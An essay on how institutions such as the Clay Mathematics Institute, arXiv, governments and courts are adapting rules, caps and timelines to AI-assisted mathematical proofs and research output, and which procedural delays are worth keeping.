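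The publication rule is awkward for a proof that exists mainly as code. Referees are supposed to verify a paper, but the draft explanations of this proof run to more than a thousand pages. The Institute can relax its conditions for a journal, including refereeing, if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The computer checks should make that advice easy to give. But someone must still publish a solution, and it is unclear under the rules whether a public collection of code would count. The Institute also refuses to consider supplementary material from the author, which could be a problem for a short paper that relied on separate code.

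The Clay Mathematics Institute has been flexible about its prize rules before. The Poincaré conjecture was the only one of its seven prize problems solved before this year. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. The Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, after other mathematicians had written out the details, and he declined it.

Machine checking puts more strain on the acceptance rule, which does not distinguish between confidence in a proof and understanding of it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told reporters that a proof that passed the computer's check would very probably satisfy him too, but that he did not yet understand this one and would "have to do the work", according to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof has nearly met the condition already if acceptance means confidence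 that the theorem is true, but two years may be too short if it means understanding. Bridson's November statement that the journey to "real understanding will be long and difficult" suggests that he cares about understanding, though it does not commit the Institute to that meaning.

The rules for the Riemann hypothesis prize allow an award to one person, or to several solvers "or their heirs", and set no conditions on how the winner found the solution. On a plain reading, Alpöge could receive the whole $1 million. However, the Institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on someone's earlier published insights, and may include that person in the award. Alpöge named the 1969 proof that he used as a model, but Claude learned from a vast published literature, and it is hard to tell which parts of that literature supplied Claude's ideas.

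OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a harder case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the solvers as 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians, while the paper lists OpenAI as its author. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) pointed out that the solution closely followed a strategy suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. A prize committee would have to divide the credit among a company, its staff and at least three outsiders. The prize rules mention heirs, which suggests that the drafters had only human winners in mind.

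AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing power to try to solve such problems, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, so the prize money can hardly be their incentive. They would gain more from the recognition, which gives the Institute a good reason to be careful about what it certifies.

### Caps and bans at arXiv

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them), has already changed its rules. It relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that they could once spot excessive submitters easily, because there was a practical limit to how many independent papers anyone could produce. With AI tools, nobody knows where that limit is.

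arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second about two. The latest month also brought almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in the last two years, while those elsewhere doubled. Some of the sixfold rise must reflect the growing number of people who study AI, so it is a poor measure of how much AI writes. The doubling in other fields is harder to explain that way.

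Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. An older limit of three papers under review at once still applies. Rejected papers count towards the monthly total because moderators have to read them too. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five colleagues taking turns could post ten papers a month. At two a month, one person would need about 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts.

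Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. If so, a cap on submissions will stop most of the excess and barely affect anyone else. But it will also delay an honest mathematician who uses AI to prove five good theorems a month, because it applies regardless of a paper's quality. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what good practice should be.

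In an earlier change, Dietterich announced in May that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if there was "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or leftover instructions to a chatbot, that they had not checked AI-generated text. Someone who writes a paper in six hours, as in the earlier example, could now lose a year of access. ETV Bharat (2026) adds that after the year is up, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. That protects arXiv's moderators but sends the papers to reviewers elsewhere, who are also short of time.

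How far other platforms should follow is in dispute. In *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, Jones (2026) reports that the cap has intensified the debate over how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality work.

### What mathematicians have asked for

Most other changes in mathematics are still recommendations. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for every result and citation. It also asks that credit go only to people, and that professional organisations insist on peer-reviewed publication and consider requiring a human description of any central argument that a machine produced. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

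The June declaration complains of results announced "on market timelines" before mathematicians can evaluate them. Alpöge announced his proof without a full paper the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He acknowledged that people could view the timing cynically and said he planned a proper written account, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

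However, the Lean community confirmed the main theorem within a day, faster than any journal could have. The declaration's demand for peer review makes more sense for the remaining work of explaining the proof, tracing its sources and judging what is new in it. Alper and colleagues also recommend formal verification where appropriate. A journal could require it before sending a long AI-assisted proof to referees, who would then spend their time on explanation and significance instead of looking for mistakes.

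That would help much less outside mathematics. No kernel can check whether a biologist ran an experiment or whether a historian quoted a letter fairly. Software can check that a reference exists, which would catch some of the papers that arXiv now penalizes. But someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Many journals, publishers and professional bodies have written their own guidelines on disclosing AI use, according to the declaration. Under these guidelines, reviewers learn that an author used AI, but they don't get more time to review the work.

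### Superintelligence in government documents

Bridson compared mathematics to a canary in a coal mine, an early sign of what AI will do to science and society. In government, an official may have too many applications to read, but a legislature's main difficulty is that AI can change several times while legislators are writing one law. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that democracies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

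The United States government began using the word "superintelligence" in formal agreements in September 2026. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

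The accord's contents are quite ordinary, although its title treats its subject as unprecedented. Listed companies already use internal controls, auditors and board committees to keep their accounts honest. But unlike a company that falsifies its accounts, one that ignores the accord breaks only a promise, not the law. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment makes someone responsible for oversight but doesn't make the companies' promises legally binding.

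Four days before the accord, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States said both governments had agreed to the term. China's statement, published the next day, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November, and the two governments announced no limit on what either country may build.

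The incident channel may be more useful than the name. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain the attack before anyone mistook it for a deliberate act. Officials would get information faster, and people would still decide how to respond. The channel's value depends on whether both governments use it even when an incident embarrasses them.

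New York's RAISE Act regulates the developers of the most advanced models. It requires them to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union amended its AI law in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from 2 December 2026, about four months after it came into force. Rules for hiring software or medical devices can take longer to take effect than a ban on a narrow kind of harm because they need technical standards and people who know how to apply them.

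### Which delays are worth keeping

Ziad Alzaidi, a management consultant, argues in the Oman Observer's *The singularity and our institutions* (2026) that public institutions were designed for scarce expertise, slow information and plans that lasted three to five years. He thinks the greatest danger is that they stay slower than the world they govern. But he also wants them to keep people in charge of decisions that need political accountability, ethical judgement or legitimacy. His advice is hard to apply to whole institutions because a single slow procedure often serves several purposes.

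The Clay Institute's two-year wait, for example, gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, understand the argument and settle who deserves credit. Proof checkers have sped up only the first. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows the danger of moving too soon. Within two days, the European Mathematical Society joined the "celebration of this achievement", while noting that questions of authorship and credit remained open. If the Institute had paid the prize that month, it would have endorsed a solution whose written and computer-checked proofs turned out not to match.

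Some of the delay in courts helps make judgments fair. An AI system could read the documents and draft a ruling in minutes, but a hearing lets each side answer the other, written reasons let the public see why someone lost, and an appeal lets another judge correct a mistake. People are also more likely to accept a decision against them if they had a real chance to argue. A court could safely use AI to find earlier cases faster, but cutting the time a defendant has to reply would be riskier, especially if the other side could afford a better model.

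Deciding faster also lets more errors build up before anyone notices them. Suppose a benefits office decides 50 claims a day by hand and gets 2 per cent wrong, and appeals take 60 days to reveal the fault. By then, the office has wronged 60 people. If it used AI to decide 1,000 claims a day with the same error rate, it would have wronged 1,200.

But delay hurts people as well. If 1,000 people apply every day, the office that works by hand adds 950 to its backlog each day. A sensible compromise would be to let software approve clear cases at once and have a person review every refusal. Refusals need more care because a wrong one can leave a family unable to pay rent, while the office may recover money it pays out by mistake. arXiv has a similar safeguard for its bans. A moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence before anyone loses access, and the author can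 appeal.

Slow procedures are harder to defend when they are also secret. The Clay Institute's deliberations stay confidential for 50 years unless its governing bodies agree otherwise, and it will not explain its decision to the people whose work it evaluates. That may protect its advisers from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from learning from its reasoning or challenging it. If the Institute refuses or divides a prize because AI did much of the work, mathematicians will need to know how it reached that decision, since other prizes will face the same question.

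It is also weaker for technical details in laws. Mondaq reported in April that New York had finalized the RAISE Act, about nine months before it takes effect. If AI time horizons keep doubling every three and a half months, they will grow about sixfold in that period, so a threshold in a statute could be out of date before it applies to anyone. Legislators could instead decide slowly which body sets the thresholds, what evidence it must publish and how companies or citizens can appeal, then let that body update the thresholds every few months. The Clay rules already do something similar by letting the Institute relax its conditions for journals on expert advice while keeping the two-year wait.

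That arrangement moves power from elected legislators to specialists, many of whom have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would regulate. Requiring the body to publish its reasons, and making each threshold expire unless the legislature renews it, would reduce the risk this creates but take up some of the time saved. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the development of new models would give institutions longer to act before the next system arrives.
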